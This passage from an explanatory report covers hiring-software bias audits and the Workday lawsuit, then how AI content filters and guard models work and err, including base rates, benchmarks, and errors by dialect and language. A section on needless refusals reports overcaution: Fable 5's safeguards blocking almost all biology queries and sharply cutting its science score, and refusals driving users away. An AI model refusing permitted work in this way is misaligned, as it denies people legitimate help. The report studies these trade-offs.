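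The same amendment added Article 4a, which addresses a problem that New York's auditors also face. An auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing people's race, and European data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive information. Article 4a lets companies use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must secure the records, limit access, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect the people in the records but make it harder for independent researchers to check a company's figures. The article doesn't require companies to do this work, and people can still decline to state their race.

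| Law | When it applies | Does it require statistics by group? | Does it ban discriminatory results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Since July 2023 | Yes, every year | No |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | Since January 2026 | No | Yes, in employment |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | From January 2027 | No | No |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | From October 2027 | No | Existing state law does, and software is no defence |
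| EU AI Act, hiring software | From December 2027 | Bias checks, but no fixed formula | Other EU law does |

### Federal policy and the Workday lawsuit

The US government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that an impact ratio measures. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and it is also withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. None of this changes Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they have to gather the evidence themselves.

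*Mobley v. Workday* shows how difficult that is. Derek Mobley, a jobseeker who is over 40 and has a disability, says employers using Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

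In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claims against Workday go ahead as a collective action, which let lawyers invite other applicants to join. More than 15,000 people have joined. Her decision was not a finding of bias, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the legal standard at that stage as low. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, and the Duane Morris lawyers say her reasoning could make a vendor directly liable as an employer's agent. The next month she refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

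The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

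Workday is right that rejections alone prove little. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 are 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so most people would get rejections even if the software were fair. But Workday's comparison doesn't show that the software is fair either, because it concerns people who joined a lawsuit after being turned down. A better test would compare age groups at employers with the feature on and at employers with it off. Suppose that where the feature is off, 20 per cent of younger applicants and 18 per cent of older ones advance, an impact ratio of 0.90. Where it is on, 20 per cent and 14 per cent advance, a ratio of 0.70. If the jobs and applicants were otherwise similar, the lower ratio would suggest that the software was the cause.

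No one has been able to do this calculation for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the case don't include it. Local Law 144 would not have helped, since the audits it requires cover only sex and race. After nearly four years of litigation, the court still doesn't have the result, though an auditor with the right records could calculate it in an afternoon.

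### Evidence, credibility and repair

The best argument for compulsory audits is that publishing them gives outsiders evidence they would otherwise lack. Before Local Law 144, outsiders had almost no selection rates for commercial hiring tools. The law allowed Gerchick and colleagues to collect dozens of reports and find that more than half contained a ratio below 0.8. Many of those audits were poor, but researchers could identify their faults only because employers had to publish the audits.

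Critics argue that a company can use an audit to gain trust without fixing anything. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), and warn that a weak audit may give false assurance about a harmful system. Some of New York's auditors make this easier by announcing that a tool has "passed" a law that sets no pass mark. Other kinds of approval can be even vaguer. In June 2025, a month after the ruling on the age-discrimination collective, Workday announced two third-party accreditations for its "commitment to developing AI responsibly and transparently" (Fortune, 2025). Applicants over 40 can't learn from such an accreditation how often the software recommends people their age.

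Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of a published audit. Regulators and researchers can learn from even a bad one if it includes the counts. An employer choosing software should treat an audit as a set of figures to check rather than as a certificate.

There is little evidence that audits lead to repairs, and the clearest cases involve outsiders who publicly named companies. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* exposed high error rates for darker-skinned women in face-analysis software, and the vendors it named later improved their products. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews after EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The company said its own research had found that facial data added little to its predictions, so the complaint may not have been the only cause.

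Even a real improvement after an audit may have another cause. The gap between men and women in Barcelona's shortlists narrowed sharply from 2017 to 2022, years before Galdón-Clavell published the audit that measured it.

Researchers have not yet shown whether employers or vendors changed their tools after a Local Law 144 audit reported a low ratio. The comptroller found that the city rarely took enforcement action and didn't check whether employers had fixed the problems. Researchers could look for fixes by comparing each tool's ratios from year to year, but some employers delete the old audit when they post the new one.

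## How a content filter decides

Unlike a bias audit, a content filter makes a decision of its own about every message, while the user waits.

A customer might ask a pet shop's chatbot, "Next door's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to keep it quiet?" The customer may want a calming treat or a poison. Large services often put a message like this through several checks, starting with those that need the least computing power. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists blocklists, hash matching, automated systems and reasoning models among the company's guardrails.

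### From word list to verdict

The simplest check is a word list, where software blocks any message that contains a banned word. This costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can work out why a message was blocked. But the check doesn't take meaning into account. The dog message passes because it contains no obviously bad word, while a list that included "kill" would block a message from a customer who wanted to kill fleas.

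If the customer attaches a photo, the service may compare it with known illegal images, chiefly child sexual abuse material. The software calculates a short code from the photo, called a hash, and searches an index for similar codes. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial tool, says each match includes a distance, which shows how much the two images differ. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, its index holds images that its own staff have flagged or that come from a vetted library kept by Thorn, a child-protection organisation. A match is therefore strong evidence, and OpenAI reports every case it finds.

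Matching can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, so services add a classifier, a model that scores new material. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build such a classifier for abuse images. A developer can train it on real abuse images, which are illegal for most people to possess, or combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method uses nudity and estimated age as proxies for abuse, so it misses some abuse that the first would catch.

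Text classifiers work the same way. The dog message might score 0.4 for illegal activity and 0.2 for violence, so it would pass with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.3.

A borderline message may then go to a guard model that takes a written policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a free model of this kind, which gives its reasoning along with a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on the policy's wording. A policy that the testing company Artificial Analysis wrote for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* counts physical harm to animals as violence. A policy that mentioned only people might let the dog message through.

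The service still has to choose what to do with a flagged message. It can refuse, answer with a warning, or queue the message for a human reviewer. Some companies send it to a weaker model instead. Anthropic did this with biology and cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, and told users when it happened, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

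### One message, a conversation or an account

A filter that checks each message separately can't take earlier messages into account. The dog message would look more harmful if the customer had just asked which foods are toxic to dogs, and less harmful if the customer had asked how to make friends with a nervous dog.

Some newer filters use more information. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate checks on requests and replies with a single classifier that evaluates each reply alongside the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations and can stop an answer partway through, and automated systems that look for patterns across several conversations. Companies can also act on repeated behaviour by an account. OpenAI uses automated checks and human reviewers to look for biological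 misuse of its image generator, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern.

The pet shop gets little of this if it buys a filter that scores single messages. To get more, it would have to store and analyse its customers' conversations, which carries its own privacy risk. Checking replies also takes time. Artificial Analysis points out that a service may have to hold back the chatbot's answer until the filter has checked it.

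### How developers build a guard model

The developer first lists and defines the categories of harm. People or other models then label examples as harmful or harmless. The developer trains the filter model on these examples and sets a threshold score for flagging content.

A traditional classifier learns the policy only from thousands of labelled examples, and sometimes it learns the wrong rule. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the company's classifier tended to treat mentions of some groups as hateful. To correct this, OpenAI generated sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a real group, which made the sentence hateful, or with a random object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to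 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Anthropic uses written rules, which it calls a constitution, to generate training examples for its filter. To change what the filter blocks, it rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer only has to edit the policy. OpenAI trained the underlying system by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about how a policy applied. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for teenage users in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, so the same model can now apply different rules to a 15-year-old and an adult.

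OpenAI says that this flexible approach can still be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples. In a test that applied several policies to each text, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for only 46.3 per cent of texts, and the company's internal version did so for 52.2 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025).

### Two lists, two verdicts

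Developers disagree about what belongs on the list. One of NVIDIA's guard models uses 23 categories, and OpenAI's moderation model uses 13. Going by the names and definitions of the categories, they would treat these invented texts as follows:

| Text | NVIDIA's list | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| "You can stop taking your heart tablets once you feel better." | Unauthorised advice | No category |
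| "The damn printer has jammed again." | Profanity | No category |
| "Vaccines cause autism." | Misinformation | No category |
| "Here is how to shoplift." | Illegal activity | Illicit |

The sentence about heart tablets could kill someone, but OpenAI's model has no category for it. A hospital that used the model as its only filter would miss the sentence, however low it set the threshold. A company using NVIDIA's list, though, would have more trouble with a customer who swears.

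Guard models also give different verdicts on harder cases, and sometimes the benchmark's own answer is doubtful. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) shows four models' verdicts on a request for an essay arguing that deaths during China's Great Leap Forward were exaggerated. The benchmark labels the request unsafe under "Criminal Planning/Confessions", a category that fits poorly with a request for bad history. Three models classified it as safe, and only the researchers' own model, which they had trained on GuardEval's data, classified it as unsafe. That training probably also contributed to the model's overall score of 0.83, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Meta's Llama Guard.

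### Why most flags can be wrong

Most flags from the hospital chatbot's filter were wrong because few messages were harmful, and a much more accurate filter can have the same problem. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore catches 950, misses 50 and flags 9,990 harmless messages.

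Recall = harmful messages caught / all harmful messages = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

Precision = harmful messages caught / all flags = 950 / 10,940 = 8.7%

Recall is 100 per cent minus the false negative rate. Precision, which auditors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, and here it is below 9 per cent. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need 91 hours to check them all.

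The service can move the threshold, with results that might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 60 false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. Lowering it from middle to low adds 999 for each one. A service that looks for threats to children might accept that many, but a pet shop wouldn't.

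Real base rates can be lower still. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of its turns would break the company's harassment policy, or 86 in a million. The filter in the example would flag about 82 of those 86 turns along with 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. However, the estimate covers replies from a model trained to behave well, and harmful requests from users may be more common.

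One remedy is to run a second, better check on whatever the first one flags. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 903 of the 950 harmful messages and only 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 90 per cent, but the number of missed harmful messages would nearly double, from 50 to 97. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because filters tend to wrongly flag the same harmless messages. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this arrangement, with a first stage that needs little compute and is set to flag messages readily.

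### How well current filters perform

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, has three possible verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. It appears twice here because someone has to decide how to treat the controversial texts:

| Guard model | Harmful text caught (recall) | Safe text allowed |
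|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 54% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 77% | 69% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 93% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 45% | 88% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 33% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 25% | 93% |

The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision, using the same identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute. The paper's charts imply lower figures for every model here except Qwen Guard, but those charts are inconsistent with the paper's precision and accuracy scores.

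Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall, the share of harmful text they catch, because they consider missing harm worse than flagging safe text. But a filter that flagged everything would rank first on recall. Comparing models that allow the same share of safe text is fairer. When both allow 93 per cent of safe text, Qwen Guard catches nearly twice as much harmful text as OpenAI's model, so its lead doesn't come only from a stricter setting.

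All of these filters would flag a smaller share of a pet shop's traffic than they did of the texts in this test. The safe texts all came from a collection that the researchers had sorted using scores from Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google. They counted a text as unsafe if any score was above 0.5, so a text whose highest score was 0.49 counted as safe. A guard model that flagged that text was marked wrong for disagreeing with another filter about a borderline case. More than half the texts in the test were unsafe, which makes precision look far better than it would be in use.

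OpenAI's own results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are hard to square with that last row. The usual combined score is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.80 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a public chatbot, about 7 per cent of them toxic. Harsh and colleagues got 0.38 with the same model, so the difference must come from the test texts, their labels and the policy that the model received. A company that wants to know how a guard model will perform has to test it with the company's own policy and messages.

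Subject matter makes a large difference as well. In the tests by Harsh and colleagues, the average model caught 78 per cent of texts about suicide and self-harm but only 43 per cent of threats. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, built a test from more than 150 official policies, covering subjects such as money laundering and forged evidence. These are some of the shares of harmful text that the filters caught:

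| Filter | Social media messaging | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 90% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 28% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 15% | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |

Microsoft's filter probably scored so low because its categories didn't cover most of these harms. A bank that installed it to stop fraud would get almost no protection, even though the filter was working as designed.

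OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of two checks, one on prompts and one on images. Prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures yielded 3,112 images, of which 685 broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2 per cent of those 685, the image check 87.3 per cent, and the two together 96.1 per cent. If the checks failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the same images. Both missed 27, so their failures overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

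OpenAI also reports that 99.1 per cent of the outputs were safe. That figure includes the 2,427 images that broke no rule; the filters missed 3.9 per cent of the images that did. On a later test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent of such prompts still led to a forbidden image, depending on the model. The rate was highest, at about 3 per cent, for pictures connected with crime and other wrongdoing. Neither system card reports how many harmless requests the filters blocked while achieving these high catch rates. Determined users sometimes evade filters of every kind, and a test with a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of how often they succeed.

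### Disagreement about hate speech

*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some sentences also included a call for exclusion or violence. Because every system got the same sentences, any difference in the verdicts had to come from the systems.

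Mistral's moderation tool was the most likely to label a sentence hateful. OpenAI's was less consistent, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more moderate. The systems agreed more on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education, class and personal interests. Decisions on sentences about Christians also varied widely.

Some of this disagreement may be about definitions. OpenAI's moderation categories limit "hate" to attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability and caste, but not class or education. Under the same categories, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment. Two filters could therefore both rate such a sentence as nasty but label it differently. A platform that removes hate but tolerates rudeness would then treat the sentence differently depending on which filter it had bought.

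A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive, including some that used a slur in a compliment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated the slur as harmful anyway, while the other systems gave more weight to the sentiment of the whole sentence. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves, so a filter that blocks every slur can silence the people it is meant to protect. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the exact pattern may have changed. It may also differ for real abuse, most of which is less crude than the template sentences.

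### Needless refusals and computing costs

Developers' own figures suggest that narrow filters now need much less computing and refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which mainly guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, increased computing by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The next version starts with a check that reuses calculations the main model has already made, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This version adds about 1 per cent to computing and, in a month of real use, refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. OpenAI's checks are more elaborate, and in some launches its safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all the computing used.

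A content filter that rarely triggers overall can still block a few people constantly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because it feared the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company said that more than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 per cent. Someone using the model to write marketing copy might never have noticed the filter, while a biology student would have triggered it all day.

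In August Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained the classifier and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology-related switches in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says everyday questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly get through, though the filter still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, but it doesn't report what share of risky requests either version catches. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

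Needless refusals also drive away the developer's customers. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a September update would cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60 per cent per session for some users. Even so, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and said it would keep blocking some harmless requests. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Its users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

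## Filter errors by dialect, identity and language

Some people trigger filters simply by writing as they normally do, and they may find the cause harder to work out than a biology student whose subject keeps getting blocked. Filters can fail the same community in two ways. Over-flagging means treating a group's harmless speech as harmful more often than other people's. Under-protection means missing harmful speech more often when it is in a particular language or dialect, or aimed at its speakers.

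### Judging a message by its words

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 messages with a certain slur, and labellers marked 950 of them as hateful. A filter that flags every message with the slur is right about 95 per cent of them, so training does little to make it use the rest of the message. The other 50 may come mostly from members of the group the slur targets, who use the word for themselves, and the filter wrongly flags them all. It may also miss a message that compares the group to animals in polite language, because those words rarely appeared in hateful examples.

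Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to expose such errors. They interviewed staff at 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate, and wrote 3,728 short test messages. Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful messages, and the other 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. The results for two commercial filters, from December 2020 and January 2021, included these:

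| Type of message | Should the filter flag it? | Flagged by Perspective | Flagged by SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Yes | 100% | 5% |
| Attack using a slur | Yes | 66% | 50% |
| Slur that group members use for themselves | No | 72% | 82% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | No | 84% | 20% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | No | 96% | 4% |
| Harmless swearing | No | 2% | 0% |

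SiftNinja missed nearly all the threats to shoot people but flagged most of the harmless uses of slurs. Perspective caught every threat but also flagged most of the statements objecting to hate. Both handled swearing well, probably because training data contain many harmless examples of it.

Some harmful messages contain no suspicious words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". This is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but not if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. A filter that sees only the message has to treat both cases alike. Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection both result from judging a message by its wording instead of by what the sender is doing. They have a commercial interest in this argument, because two of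 them founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third advises it.

### The people who label the examples

Filters also learn from labellers' mistakes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets, labelled by online workers, that researchers often used to train filters. A filter they trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in English more typical of White Americans.

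The filter's overall accuracy was higher for AAVE, at 94 per cent against 88. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the filter worked better for AAVE speakers. The 46 per cent may be too low, because it was calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. If a worker wrongly labelled a harmless AAVE tweet offensive and the filter labelled it offensive too, that counted as a correct result.

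To test whether context changed the labels, the researchers had new workers label 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group were told to consider the writer's likely race. When asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, workers without context answered "yes" for 42.5 per cent of the AAVE tweets, compared with 33.1 per cent for those who saw the dialect and 30.1 per cent for those told to consider race. Seeing the dialect did not significantly change how often workers found a tweet offensive themselves.

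The experiment shows that the labels depended partly on what workers knew about the writer, but it doesn't show which labels were right. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers didn't train a filter on the new labels to see whether its errors changed.

Labellers' views can produce both kinds of error. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study, also led by Maarten Sap, in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAVE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would tend to remove posts written in AAVE and leave anti-Black abuse online.

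### Dialects of English

Newer studies have tested filters on the same message in several dialects. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) examined filters for image generators. They took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects. These are the results for NSFW-T, an open-source filter, and OpenAI's moderation tool:

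| Dialect of the prompt | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| AAVE | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in Standard American English, but flagged fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's tool hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect. It missed 70 per cent of harmful prompts in Standard American English, which matters more than its slightly higher miss rate in most other dialects.

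To test whether the filters were reacting only to unfamiliar spelling, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point. In one example, a prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in Standard American English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAVE. But the AAVE version also described the boy's jump as "sick", which may explain some of the increase. No native speakers checked the dialect versions.

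Some safeguards change the picture without refusing the request, so people may not realise they have been affected. PromptGuard, which adds safety instructions to the prompt in numerical form, moved the picture noticeably away from the request for about 20 per cent of harmless prompts in the standard dialect and 40 to 50 per cent of those in the other dialects. These figures come from an automatic comparison of text and image, which can also count a change of style as censorship.

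Retraining can shift a filter's errors from missing false claims to wrongly flagging true ones. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems for detecting false claims in 50 English dialects. When people had written the original text, systems trained only on Standard American English missed more false claims in 33 of the dialects. Systems trained on dialect versions instead wrongly flagged more true claims in 43 dialects. Those trained on both standard and dialect versions over-flagged in all 50, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, though one older system accounted for much of that average.

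One model's F1 score rose from 87 to 97 per cent after training on dialects. A company that looked only at this score would have seen a clear improvement, but not which mistakes remained or whom they affected.

Lucas and colleagues used grammatical rules to create the dialect versions because they knew of no collection of false claims originally written in these dialects. They argue that real dialect would cause even more errors, since it also differs in vocabulary and style. But the rules produced phrases such as "Our democracys are", which might confuse a detector more than a real speaker's writing would. The study is good evidence that training changes the direction of the errors, but weaker evidence of how large the errors are in practice.

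### Eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. They used *HateCheck* and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of similar tests in ten other languages, with messages that native speakers wrote or checked. In each of the 11 languages, they compared harmless messages that resemble hate with hateful ones that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, such as a statement that a group belongs in a zoo.

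The researchers measured how often each system gave a randomly chosen hateful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. They compared each system's result with native speakers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless messages. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

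Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55 per cent of the harmless messages as hateful. The systems did well by comparison because the messages were hard to agree on.

In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of harmless messages flagged and the second is the share of hateful messages missed:

| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | PolyGuard |
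|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 31% / 83% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The word list flagged no harmless messages in Hindi, but only because its Hindi entries were in a different script from the messages and matched nothing. Looking only at false positives would therefore make it seem that Hindi speakers got the best service. PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

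Larger models improved hate detection much more in some languages than in others. In nine languages, Qwen3Guard's average score for telling hateful from harmless messages rose from 0.65 for the small version to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

Some difference between the best and worst languages would appear by chance even if a system served them all equally. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages, a test with 100 messages per language would show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and the worst. In their own results, the large Qwen3Guard's gap in over-flagging was no larger than chance would produce, but its gap in missed hate was 69 points, compared with about 24 expected by chance.

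These guard models normally judge requests to chatbots, so they may perform better on that task. In every language except English, the tests also didn't measure over-flagging of reclaimed slurs, meaning slurs that group members use for themselves. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves these out because most of its languages have no direct equivalents of the English ones.

### The same sentence about different groups

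Differences between groups can also come from the test itself. Suppose a filter flags 2 per cent of ordinary harmless sentences and 70 per cent of harmless sentences containing a reclaimed slur, whichever group they concern. If a test has 100 ordinary sentences about one group, the filter flags about two. If it has 90 ordinary sentences and ten containing reclaimed slurs about another group, the filter flags about nine. The false positive rates are 2 and 9 per cent only because the test uses a different mix of sentences for each group.

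Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this problem by using 421 *HateCheck* sentences that exist in seven versions, with only the name of the group changed. They gave the sentences to four recent language models from Chinese developers. In the full test, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless messages about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs. When only the group name varied, its excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, and most other gaps in false positives largely disappeared.

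The model Hy4 Preview still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual, but the version about trans people as hate. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent, so the usual headline score would not have revealed these gaps.

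These results suggest that a higher false positive rate for one group doesn't prove that a filter penalises posts just for mentioning that group. The errors can still cause harm. If people in one group use reclaimed slurs and a filter removes their posts, it silences them more often than others. To fix this, the developer has to teach the filter to recognise reclaimed uses of slurs rather than mentions of the group's name.

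Wang and Song changed only the group named, so their study also cannot settle the question of dialect. Their criticism applies to Sap and colleagues' comparison of AAVE tweets with other tweets, which differed in content as well as dialect. It does not apply to the labelling experiment, where every group of workers saw the same tweets, or to the rewritten image prompts.

### Changing the threshold for one dialect

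If a filter flags too much harmless speech in a dialect, the company could raise the threshold for messages in that dialect, but that also lets more abuse through. In this invented example, the filter checks 1,000 harmless messages and 50 abusive ones in each variety of English:

| Messages and threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Abusive messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, 0.5 | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 50 |
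| Dialect, 0.5 | 200 of 1,000 | 10 of 50 |
| Dialect, 0.8 | 50 of 1,000 | 25 of 50 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rates match, but the filter misses half the abuse in the dialect and only a fifth of the abuse in Standard English. If people who write in the dialect mostly talk to one another, they also receive most of the abuse that the filter misses in that dialect. The filter is no better at telling abusive messages from harmless ones, so by reducing over-flagging, the company has left dialect speakers less protected.

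Separate thresholds work better when a filter ranks messages equally well in both varieties but gives one of them higher scores overall. In the 11-language study, the toxicity classifier gave a typical harmless message a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold makes little sense for it. But the classifier performed close to chance in every language, so separate thresholds would mainly have traded wrongly flagged harmless messages for missed harmful ones, or the reverse.

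Raising a filter's confidence threshold removes few false positives when the filter assigns them high confidence. In the false-claims study, 81 per cent of the false positives caused by dialect had a confidence above 0.95, so even a threshold of 0.95 would have left those errors in place.

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 on four commercial filters and found that changing the threshold could make treatment of different groups either more or less equal. The study used the same threshold for every group, so it did not directly test separate thresholds. A company that wanted separate thresholds would also have to identify each writer's dialect, and abusers could switch to the dialect with the more lenient threshold.

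### Local labels and local filters

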